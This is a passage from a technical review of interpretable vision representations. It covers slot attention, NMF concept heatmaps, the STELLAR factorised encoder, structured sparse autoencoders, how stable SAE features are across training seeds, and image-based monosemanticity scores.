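Slot attention (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020, *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*) groups an image into objects by summarising it in a small set of vectors, called slots. For each location in the image, a softmax over the slots gives weights that sum to one, so the slots compete for it. The method then updates each slot using a weighted average of the features at all locations, and it repeats these steps three times in the experiments. The slots start as random draws from the same distribution, so any slot can represent any object.

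The resulting groups matched the true objects almost perfectly on two sets of simple artificial scenes, scoring 98.8% and 99.5% on a measure of agreement between groupings, and scored 91.3% on a third set. But the decoder receives only the slots, so each slot has to contain its object's location as well as its appearance.

Real photographs are harder, but according to *QASA* (2026), the later method DINOSAUR handles them better by reconstructing a pretrained encoder's features instead of pixels. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that slot attention still depends too much on low-level features, and that the encoder can't be fine-tuned because reconstruction needs a stable feature space.

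### Heatmaps from matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can separate content and location in a finished model. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, put the activations of a convolutional network into a table A with one row for every position in every image. They then computed

A ≈ HW, with no negative entries in H or W

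Each row of W is a concept vector that all the images share. The matching column of H gives the concept's strength at each position, so it can be rearranged into one heatmap per image. The algorithm has no information about which positions are neighbours, so shuffling the rows of A would give the same concepts. Any coherent region in a heatmap therefore comes from the network's activations, not the factorisation.

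In pictures of a gymnast, with only one concept, the heatmap covered most of her body. Two concepts separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth covered the beam. The heatmaps were coarse because deep layers of a convolutional network have few spatial positions. In five sets of pictures, single-concept heatmaps overlapped with the main object by 41% to 65%. The best specialised segmentation methods reached more than 90% on three of those sets. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which NMF gave more interpretable concepts than k-means or principal component analysis.

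*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) averages a model's activations over all positions in each random image crop, then factorises the averages into concepts. Averaging removes most of the location information, so the method recovers it afterwards by tracing each concept's coefficient back to the pixels that influence it. In one example, a classifier labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed only which region mattered, whereas the two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling. CRAFT's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a model's output in two of the three scenarios tested.

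### STELLAR's two factors

All these NMF methods start from a finished model. STELLAR, the encoder by Zhao and colleagues introduced above, outputs the two factors itself:

Z = LS, with 0 ≤ Lᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ = 1 for every patch i

The semantic matrix S contains the concept tokens, and row i of the localisation matrix L contains their weights in patch i. Unlike in NMF, S may contain negative numbers. Each image also has its own S, whereas Collins and colleagues' method uses the same concept vectors for all images.

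Suppose an image has a row of four patches and two concept tokens, dog = (2, 0) and grass = (0, 1). At first the dog fills the first patch and half of the second. The picture then shifts one patch to the right, and more grass appears on the left.

| Patch | Weights before (dog, grass) | Patch vector before | Weights after | Patch vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
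| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Three of the four patch vectors change, but S stays the same. It would have to change if the shift brought something new into the picture, such as a fence.

To compute S, STELLAR adds learned query vectors, one for each concept token, to the patch tokens at the input of a ViT. They pass through the same layers as the patches, and their outputs are the concept tokens. The patch tokens' outputs form a second matrix, U, which STELLAR uses to compute the weights:

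L = softmax(cos(UW₁, SW₂) / 0.06)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned linear maps, and cos is the cosine similarity between each patch and each concept token. The softmax runs over the concept tokens, so they compete for each patch as slots do.

A small six-layer decoder receives only the product LS and tries to reconstruct the image by predicting codes for VQGAN, an existing image model that turns such codes into pixels. Since the decoder never receives U directly, the concept tokens together must contain everything it needs to reconstruct the image.

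The separation between "what" and "where" isn't strict. With 16 tokens, a patch's weights can vary in 15 independent ways. If one token represents bright grass and another dark grass, L can describe every shade in between, which is information about appearance. Zhao and colleagues measure how L responds to shifts but not how much information it contains about appearance.

### Giving tokens a shared meaning

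Reconstruction alone doesn't require a dog token in one picture to resemble a dog token in another. STELLAR therefore compares all concept tokens with 16,384 learned prototypes. A small network h maps token sⱼ to a vector of length 1, and a softmax turns its similarity to each prototype cₖ into an assignment:

qⱼₖ = exp(cₖ · h(sⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(cₘ · h(sⱼ)/τ)

Training could make these assignments more decisive by sending every token to the same prototype. To prevent this, STELLAR uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the assignment table until each token's assignments sum to 1 and each prototype receives an equal share of the total.

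For example, let token A have the assignments (0.9, 0.1) to two prototypes and token B have (0.6, 0.4). The first prototype receives 1.5 in total and the second only 0.5. After balancing, A has about (0.71, 0.29) and B has (0.29, 0.71), so B now belongs mainly to the second prototype. The clustering loss is the cross-entropy between the balanced assignments q̃ and the original ones:

L_cluster = −average over tokens of Σₖ q̃ⱼₖ log qⱼₖ

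Some things appear in photographs more often than others, so giving each prototype an equal share may spread common things like sky and grass over many prototypes and combine several rare things in one.

Another loss makes tokens stable across different views of an image. For this loss, STELLAR has to match tokens between views, because the same query may represent the dog in one view and the grass in the other. Matching each token to the nearest one in the other view isn't always enough. Suppose one view has tokens A and B, and the other has X and Y. A is at distance 1 from X and 2 from Y, while B is at distance 1.5 from X and 5 from Y, so both are nearest to X. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total distance of 6, whereas pairing A with Y and B with X gives only 3.5.

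STELLAR solves a softened version of this problem, known as optimal transport:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖s′ᵢ − sⱼ‖ − εH(P), where every row and column of P sums to 1/r

The entry Pᵢⱼ measures how strongly token i of one view matches token j of the other, r is the number of tokens, and H(P) is the entropy of the table. The entropy term allows a fast solution. For 64 images at a time, exact matching took about six times as long as encoding the images, and the softened version was over 100 times faster. The model then learns to predict, from each token in the altered view, the balanced prototype assignment of that token's partner. If an altered view hides the dog completely, the matching still gives the dog token a partner, which can only add noise.

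According to the appendix, the altered views for concept tokens are masked versions of the image, while small crops are used to align the CLS token. Masking removes some patches and leaves the rest in place. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the masked views are also cropped differently. If they aren't, the loss on concept tokens never compares shifted images, and the tokens must become stable under shifts in some other way.

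Finally, a diversity term keeps the tokens of one image apart. Each token is scaled to length 1 and adds a penalty of −log(δ/2), where δ is the distance to the nearest other token. The penalty is 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 3.0 at a distance of 0.1. The full training objective is a weighted sum of all these losses.

### Stability, reconstruction and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues first moved a crop across an image by 5 to 30 pixels. S remained almost constant while L changed steadily with the distance, as intended, although 30 pixels is less than two patches. They then randomly cropped images to between 50% and 100% of their area and compared the average token before and after. STELLAR's average was about as stable as DINO's, while MAE's changed more and TiTok's changed by far the most. Like STELLAR, TiTok describes an image with a few tokens, but it has no separate localisation matrix.

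Increasing the number of tokens from 8 to 24 improved reconstruction but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on the average token. In *STELLAR*, the slides of their conference talk, Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to meaning being more concentrated with few tokens and the tokens being more expressive with many. They chose 16 as a compromise.

The next table compares encoders on ImageNet. FID measures how much the statistics of reconstructed images differ from those of real ones, and LPIPS measures how different each reconstruction looks from its original. Lower is better for both. The last column shows how often an image's nearest training images predict its class correctly. All models except the last STELLAR version are listed as ViT-B, and TiTok uses its own, larger decoder.

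| Representation | Vectors | FID | LPIPS | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, CLS token | 1 | – | – | 76.46% | 74.69% |
| DINO, patch tokens | 196 | 3.27 | 0.212 | 70.31% | 54.41% |
| MAE, patch tokens | 196 | 3.02 | 0.207 | 66.32% | 25.82% |
| TiTok | 32 | 2.75 | 0.328 | 33.42% | 7.30% |
| TiTok | 64 | 1.99 | 0.257 | 32.87% | 7.29% |
| STELLAR | 16 | 3.06 | 0.208 | 73.26% | 67.25% |
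| STELLAR, patch tokens U | 196 | 2.85 | 0.209 | 72.21% | 64.71% |
| STELLAR, ViT-H | 16 | 2.60 | 0.173 | 79.10% | 77.31% |

Zhao and colleagues report an FID of 2.60 and an accuracy of 79.10% for STELLAR in their ICML 2026 abstract, without naming the model's size. Both figures come from ViT-H. At the much smaller size used for DINO and MAE, STELLAR reconstructs images about as well as MAE and is 6.9 points more accurate than MAE, but it is 3.2 points less accurate than DINO's CLS token. The gap to DINO may be wider, since Caron and colleagues reported 78.2% for DINO at that size.

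TiTok's reconstructions have the lowest FID in the table but the worst LPIPS scores, so they look realistic overall but resemble the original images less. Comparing TiTok and STELLAR by token count alone favours STELLAR, because its decoder receives 196 rows of weights in addition to the 16 tokens, and TiTok's decoder receives no such weights.

Zhao and colleagues also tested segmentation by training a linear classifier to label every patch. The scores below are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. The comparison includes iBOT, which both aligns views and predicts masked features.

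| Model | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 30.9 | 29.4 | 76.4 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 26.9 | 26.8 | 79.3 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | 31.8 | 25.7 | 77.1 |
| STELLAR, ViT-B | 31.3 | 27.7 | 81.8 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 36.2 | 35.2 | 78.1 |
| STELLAR, ViT-H | 36.7 | 33.3 | 85.7 |

STELLAR does well on segmentation, particularly on Pascal VOC. But the classifier used the ordinary patch tokens U, not the factorised representation LS. The scores therefore show that STELLAR's training produces good patch tokens, but they don't measure how well 16 concept tokens would support segmentation.

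Zhao and colleagues suggest that STELLAR is especially suited to complex scenes with many objects, because averaging the tokens blurs the main subject of simpler pictures. ViT-B's lower accuracy than DINO on pets (89.7% against 93.8%) and food (74.1% against 79.3%) fits this explanation. Their language experiment, which trained a small layer to match frozen image features with CLIP's text encoder, fits it less well. COCO captions often mention several things, yet STELLAR found the right caption for 22.3% of COCO images, compared with 29.4% for iBOT.

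### Which parts of the training matter

The table below shows the results when Zhao and colleagues left out parts of the training objective. All versions use ViT-B. The decoder has no extra fine-tuning, so the full version's FID is 3.14 rather than 3.06.

| Version | FID | ImageNet linear probe | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 3.14 | 73.26% | 31.33 |
| No reconstruction | – | 72.44% | 29.94 |
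| No clustering and no alignment | 3.21 | 52.07% | 20.46 |
| Alignment without clustering | 3.62 | 42.14% | 18.90 |
| Clustering without alignment | 8.95 | 2.73% | 1.93 |
| No alignment of the CLS token | 3.26 | 70.79% | 30.20 |
| No diversity term | 3.25 | 72.05% | 30.10 |

Clustering and alignment improve accuracy only when used together, and either one alone reduces it. Clustering alone makes the representation nearly useless, perhaps because its targets come from the model's own assignments, which can be spread evenly across clusters and clear-cut without depending on what the image shows.

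Without clustering or alignment, accuracy falls to 52.07%, below the 66.32% of the MAE from which training started. Reconstructing images from a few tokens therefore doesn't produce useful concepts by itself. Removing reconstruction lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, so most of the class information comes from clustering and alignment.

STELLAR's results also depend on its starting weights. Training raised accuracy by 6.9 points to 73.26% when it started from MAE. When it started from DINO, accuracy fell by 3.2 points to 73.31%, but segmentation on ADE20K improved from 26.87 to 28.17. From random weights, STELLAR reached only 65.28%, slightly below MAE. The main results therefore reflect both the new objective and what the MAE had already learned, and the objective seems to bring different pretrained models to about the same accuracy.

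### Testing the invariance paradox

Zhao and colleagues motivate the factorisation with what they call the "Invariance Paradox". Reconstruction needs a representation that changes when the image shifts, while recognition benefits from one that doesn't. Let t_θ X be the image X shifted by θ, and D the decoder. If D reproduces the shifted image from its representation Z, the chain rule gives approximately

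‖∂(t_θ X)/∂θ‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖∂Z/∂θ‖

where σ_max is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a small change in Z. If a small shift changes the pixels by 10 units and the decoder magnifies changes at most fivefold, Z has to change by at least 2 units. A fully invariant Z would not change at all, so it could not support reconstruction.

The inequality is correct, but it applies only to the representation as a whole, so a part or a summary of Z can still be invariant. STELLAR relies on this, since its S stays the same while its L changes. But an ordinary grid of patch vectors can also have an invariant summary. In the four-patch example, the shift changes three of the four vectors but leaves their average at (0.75, 0.625). DINO applies its loss to the CLS token, so the patch tokens can still encode location.

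The measurements support this objection. Images reconstructed from DINO's patch tokens have an FID of 3.27, close to MAE's 3.02 and STELLAR's 3.06, and their LPIPS is only slightly worse. In the cropping test, the average of these patch tokens was about as stable as STELLAR's. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that alignment "inherently discards the spatial coordinates required for reconstruction".

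The case for STELLAR is stronger when single representations are compared. DINO's CLS token gives high accuracy but cannot be used for reconstruction, while its patch tokens reconstruct well but are less accurate when averaged, particularly with nearest neighbours (54.41%, against 67.25% for STELLAR). STELLAR supports both classification and reconstruction in one representation with about a tenth as many numbers. TiTok's instability also suggests that a short list of tokens needs a separate place for location. However, storing both kinds of DINO token gives 76.46% accuracy and an FID of 3.27, so STELLAR's clearest advantage is compactness.

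A more direct test of the argument, which is still missing, would be to train the same ViT with the same alignment and reconstruction losses but let the decoder use all the patch tokens. If that model did as well as STELLAR, the factorisation would save space without resolving any conflict. If it did clearly worse, the dense grid would be part of the problem.

### Are the concept tokens concepts?

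To illustrate what a token represents, Zhao and colleagues retrieve the most similar tokens from the training images and mark the patches where each has a high weight. The examples look coherent, but the paper and its appendix contain no interpretability score or test with human observers. High accuracy isn't evidence of interpretability, because a linear probe on the average token would work equally well if each token mixed several things.

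Because the concept tokens are dense, their individual numbers are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary ViT. A person would have to interpret a token by looking at its nearest neighbours or its prototype. The prototypes are the closest thing STELLAR has to a shared dictionary, but the researchers don't report how many of the 16,384 correspond to something recognisable.

### Spatially coherent features from a sparse autoencoder

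An SAE has a shared dictionary, but each latent can activate at scattered places in the image. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give the example of a hat latent that also responds to patches of a black suit. They try to reduce such errors with a structured SAE, which uses information about image regions during training.

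They trained TopK SAEs with 114,688 latents and K = 256 on patch and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text together. Before applying the new penalties, their method divides each image into 20 regions. It treats two patches as close if the attention between them, averaged over the model's layers, is high and they lie near each other in the image. A clustering algorithm then merges close patches step by step. The method includes distance in the image because attention alone left stray patches far from the rest of their region.

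For each latent j and region g, let sᵍⱼ be the square root of the sum of squared activations over the region's patches. The two penalties are

exclusive sparsity: average over latents of (Σ_g sᵍⱼ)²

group sparsity: average over regions of Σⱼ sᵍⱼ

Exclusive sparsity discourages a latent from responding in several regions. If a latent is active at strength 1 on four patches of one region, the penalty is (√4)² = 4. If it is active on two patches in each of two regions, the penalty is (√2 + √2)² = 8. Group sparsity encourages patches in a region to share latents. The penalty is 2 for one latent active on all four patches, and 4 for four latents active on one patch each. The method computes both penalties from whether a latent is active, not how strongly, to avoid shrinking the activations.

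The regions are used only during training. Afterwards the SAE encodes each patch separately, as usual, so it remains a post-hoc method with one dictionary for all images.

Liao and colleagues measured how well the patches that activate a latent overlap with the best-matching region. At layer 15, the mean overlap was 0.516 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.594 for the structured SAE. The structured SAE used 180 to 215 active latents per token instead of 256 and still explained over 99% of the variance. However, the test regions came from the same clustering procedure as the training regions. The higher overlap therefore shows that the penalties had the intended effect, but not that the latents better match the outlines a person would draw around objects.

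A second measure gives a less favourable result. Group consistency measures how far patches in the same region activate the same latents.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive sparsity | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group sparsity | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

Exclusive sparsity improves the overlap but more than halves the consistency, probably because the penalty also discourages a latent from covering its whole region. In the formula, a latent that is active on only one patch adds 1 to the penalty, while one that covers four patches of the same region adds 4. Adding group sparsity restores some of the consistency, but the patches of a region still share fewer latents than in the ordinary SAE.

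The effect on monosemanticity is also mixed. Liao and colleagues scored each latent by how similar its activating image regions are to one another. For latents that respond to both images and text, the score rose at all four layers tested (from 0.492 to 0.518 at layer 15). The score for the text that activates these latents also rose, although the penalties apply only to image patches. For latents that respond only to images, the score rose at layer 5 but fell at layers 10, 15 and 20 (from 0.479 to 0.441 at layer 15).

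The structured SAE also has many more image-only latents, 58% at layer 15 compared with 27% for the ordinary SAE. Weighting both scores by the number of latents gives an overall image score of 0.473 at that layer, slightly below the ordinary SAE's 0.488. The overall score is also slightly lower at layers 10 and 20, and is higher only at layer 5, at 0.538 compared with 0.507. Some of the improvement among latents for both images and text may therefore come from less coherent latents moving into the image-only group.

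## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Training starts from random weights, which a program generates from a number called the seed. If researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a different seed, the new dictionary may have no counterpart to a latent they had labelled "blue feathers". The same could happen to the features of an encoder trained for sparsity. If this happens often, the features depend partly on chance and not only on the model or the images.

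### Identifiability and stability

Identifiability is a mathematical property of a training method. By the definition that Wang and colleagues use, a method has identifiable features if any two of its optimal solutions f and g satisfy

f(x) = D P g(x) for every input x

where P reorders the features and D rescales each one. Neither change affects which images activate a feature most, so both solutions have the same meaning for a reader.

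Stability is what researchers measure in practice. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, scale all atoms to length 1, match the atoms of two dictionaries one to one, and average the cosine similarity of the pairs:

stability = max over pairings π of (1/k) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′π(i)

Here k is the number of atoms, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. A score of 1 means every atom has an exact counterpart.

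Suppose a first run finds the atoms fur (1, 0, 0), wheel (0, 1, 0) and lettering (0, 0, 1). A second run finds A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and C = (0, 0.8, 0.6). These are their cosine similarities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Lettering | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best pairing is fur with A, wheel with B and lettering with C, which gives (1 + 0.28 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.63. Wheel is closer to C, but pairing those two would leave lettering with B and lower the total.

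A looser measure averages each atom's highest similarity to any atom of the other run. The result is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.80, because wheel and lettering can both match C. If a match requires a similarity above 0.5, all three atoms count as found again under this measure, although the second run has two atoms for fur and has merged the other two concepts. Under one-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7, only fur counts as found again.

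### When non-negative features are unique

Wang and colleagues prove that non-negative contrastive learning has identifiable features under these conditions:

- Every image x belongs to one or more latent classes, with probabilities P(c|x).
- Training draws the two images of a matching pair independently from the same latent class.
- For every class, at least one image belongs to it alone, so that P(c|x) = 1.

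The proof also requires as many features as latent classes. It starts with two encoders that minimise the loss. Both factorise the same co-occurrence matrix exactly, so multiplying one encoder's features by an orthogonal matrix T, which rotates or reflects them, gives the other encoder's features.

The ideal code of an image that belongs only to class c has a single non-zero entry, so multiplying it by T gives a positive multiple of row c of T. Codes cannot contain negative numbers, so this row can't either. Every class has such an image, so T has no negative entries. Because T is orthogonal, its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Two perpendicular rows without negative entries cannot both be non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so T only reorders the features.

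Natural images only partly meet these conditions. Real matching pairs fit the second condition best if the latent classes are very narrow, but the encoder may then have too few features for the proof to apply.

The condition that every class has a pure image is easier to meet for some concepts than for others. Crops count as images, and a tight crop can show only fur, but redness always appears with a texture or a shape. Wang and colleagues checked the condition on CIFAR-10 by counting the active features in each image. About 70% of the images had fewer than 20, but none had fewer than two, and only 16 had exactly two. They consider the condition approximately true and attribute the additional features to noisy training. But 16 images with two active features each can cover at most 32 features, so the count doesn't show that every feature has a nearly pure image.

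The learned features are also not unique when there are more features than classes. An encoder can replace a feature with the value 1 by two features with the value 0.71 each. Since 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, all inner products stay the same, and so does the loss. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that the two features are exact copies. Wang and colleagues believe that encoders usually do have more features than classes, but they treat the surplus features as inactive.

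The theorem also concerns the exact minimum of the spectral loss over all possible crops. A real run uses a finite sample, often with a different loss, and stops at an approximate solution. Two runs can therefore reach almost the same loss but learn different features.

One of their experiments tests recovery directly on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes with known properties such as size and position. For each property, the score measures how much more information about it the best feature contains than the second best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The non-negative features scored 0.065 and ordinary contrastive features scored 0.037. The improvement agrees with the theory, but both scores are very low. Wang and colleagues suspect that the standard image alterations don't suit this dataset, which is plausible because random crops teach an encoder to ignore position and size.

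### Language-model SAEs with different seeds

The most detailed measurements of stability come from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents once by encoder weights and once by atoms, and counted a latent as shared if both methods found the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

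By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities formed two groups, close matches and poor ones, so the overlap is low because some latents have no close match, not because every latent changed slightly. Using each latent's highest similarity instead of one-to-one matching hardly changed the share.

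Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

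Larger dictionaries and higher K reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss having many local minima. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it becomes more common with lower K and longer training, and both increased the overlap.

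### Stability on vision encoders

Vision SAEs can be just as unstable. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from several vision models, with four seeds each. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs had a stability of about 0.5, which they interpret to mean that roughly half of the concepts remain and half are new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every atom has a mediocre match, so their interpretation holds only if the atoms split into two groups, as Paulo and Belrose found in language models.

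Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of six vision transformers and counted a feature from the first SAE as stable if its similarity to at least one feature from the second was above 0.5. The table also shows how much variance the first SAE explained.

| Encoder | Features found again | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B | 80.4% | 71.5% |
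| CLIP | 50.1% | 72.6% |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 82.1% |

Neither the type of training nor the quality of reconstruction explains the differences. CLIP and SigLIP both learn from captions, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, yet the results differ widely within each pair. Each encoder had only two runs, so the differences may depend partly on the seeds.

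The 83.7% for DINOv2 does not necessarily contradict the stability of about 0.5, because the criteria differ. Fel and colleagues give the example of an important concept for "rabbit" whose closest match in a second run has a similarity of 0.58, which they do not consider a real counterpart. Colin and colleagues would count the concept as stable. At a similarity of 0.5, two atoms are 60 degrees apart, and only a quarter of one atom's squared length lies along the other. That similarity is far higher than expected by chance in 768 dimensions, but it is weak evidence that the two latents have the same meaning.

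### Tying atoms to real activations

To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues limit where the atoms can lie. In an archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA, where W ≥ 0 and every row of W sums to 1

The rows of A are activations and the rows of D are atoms. Geometrically, the atoms have to stay within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations. With 2,000 atoms and 250 million patch tokens, W would have 500 billion entries. The researchers therefore replace the activations with 32,000 cluster centres C from k-means, which leaves 64 million weights. The relaxed version adds a small correction:

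D = WC + Λ, where the size of Λ has a fixed limit

The correction lets atoms move slightly outside the hull, which allows the SAE to reconstruct about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. The next table compares dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) that accept negative activations.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
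|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| SAE, TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| SAE, JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is almost as stable as the NMF methods and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than the TopK SAE. As in language models, the L1 penalty gives more stable results than TopK.

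But its atoms are also much more alike. The stable rank is low when a large part of the atoms' total squared length lies along one direction. Fel and colleagues regard a low value as a sign of useful structure, but it can also mean redundancy. The two most similar atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. Similar atoms make good matches easier to find, even between different concepts. This can't explain the whole gain, though, because a stable rank of 5.9 limits the average similarity between two atoms to about 1/5.9 ≈ 0.17, far below 0.927.

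The starting point may matter more. The published code initially sets each atom equal to one cluster centre and the correction to zero. If the runs used the same centres, their dictionaries were identical before training. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched features between the layers of a language model using SAEs that all had the same seed. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint rather than the starting point.

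The constraint also requires nearly pure examples, much like the theorem for contrastive learning. If every activation combines two of three features, as in (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), no weighted average of them points along (1, 0, 0). The atoms would then be stable across training runs, but each would mix features.

High stability doesn't show that the features are correct, since a program that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would score 1. Fel and colleagues tested correctness on twelve artificial datasets, where each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were objects and measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94.5% and the TopK SAE 81.4%. The gap is substantial, because always answering "absent" would be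 right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. This result is better evidence for the relaxed archetypal SAE than its stability score, although photographs contain many more concepts and nobody knows in advance how many.

### Changing features in Sparse CLIP

There is evidence that features in sparsely trained encoders change within a single training run. Qin and colleagues examined the sparser version of Sparse CLIP after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training and listed the words and images that activated each feature most. One feature went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham". Another went from eye makeup to conjunctivitis, and a third from footballers in general to Lionel Messi. A fourth responded at first to red fruits and various creatures, then only to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, including its hips.

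These are selected examples, and Qin and colleagues don't say what share of the features changed this much. Most of the changes are between related things, such as men's faces or eyes. The labels come from the strongest activations, so a feature may have responded to a wider group throughout, with only its strongest example changing. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the changes reflect learning or noise. Either way, a label from an early checkpoint may be wrong for the finished model.

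Another run could drift differently and still end with the same set of concepts. David Beckham might be at a different coordinate, but the definition of identifiability allows such reordering. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues matched features between seeds in their main experiments. Wang and colleagues trained each model three times, and the accuracies varied by only a few tenths of a point, but encoders with different features can be equally accurate.

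Researchers could compare features from two separately trained encoders by running both on the same images and matching features whose activations rise and fall together. Comparing the encoders' weights would mean little because their internal coordinates differ, whereas two SAEs on one frozen model have atoms in the same space. Using the small Sparse CLIP models, trained on 15 million pairs, would take much less compute than repeating the full training.

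### What unstable features can still show

Two SAEs with different dictionaries can reconstruct the same frozen activations equally well. This seriously weakens the claim that an SAE has found the model's own units, because the reconstructions don't show which dictionary, if either, contains them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They raise the possibility that some features are not single directions, so different runs approximate them differently. This would fit the proposal that DINOv2 represents concepts as continuous regions, which an SAE has to cover with separate atoms.

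Claims that a concept is missing are especially weak. Stevens and colleagues found no DINOv2 latent that consistently matched CLIP's latent for crashes, but an SAE trained with another seed might have contained one. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClasSAE* that when people edit a model through an SAE, the concept they want to remove may be split across latents, mixed with others or absent. Their method uses class labels to shape the dictionary during training, which helps only when the relevant concepts are known in advance.

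Claims about a particular latent depend less on the seed. If suppressing a "blue feathers" latent changes a prediction, that direction affects the model whether or not another SAE would find it. Unstable features can be just as easy to understand as stable ones. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict where a feature would be active in a new image and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Leaving out the unstable features changed each model's median score by at most 0.033, lowering it for four models and raising it for two.

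Instability would mean something different for a sparsely trained encoder. Its features are the coordinates of its own output, so they belong to that model even if no other run reproduces them. But it would be unclear whether they reflect something general about the images or only the history of one training run.

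## Scores computed from the images that activate a feature

A feature that appears in every training run can still be uninterpretable, so researchers also need to measure how closely each feature matches a single concept. Asking people to judge tens of thousands of latents is slow, so researchers also use automatic scores. Most of these treat a feature as monosemantic if the images that activate it resemble one another, but they differ in which images they count and how they measure resemblance.

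### Three scores on four pictures

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a latent that responds to wheels, with these invented activations on four pictures:

| Picture | Activation of the wheel latent | Other active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2.0 | metal, road |
| Motorbike | 1.6 | metal, road, rider |
| Clock | 0.4 | metal, digits |
| Beach | 0 | sand, sea |

Two of the three scores need a judge model, a second image encoder that produces vectors for comparing the pictures. In this example, the cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.8 for the bicycle and the motorbike, 0.3 for the clock and either of them, and 0.1 for the beach and any other picture.

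Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define Clarity as the average similarity over all pairs of activating images:

Clarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the judge's vector for image i, and n is the number of images. Dreyer and colleagues take the images with the highest activations, 30 per neuron in their ImageNet experiments, and crop each to the part that matters for the neuron. For the wheel latent, the top two images give a score of 0.80, and the top three give (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.47.

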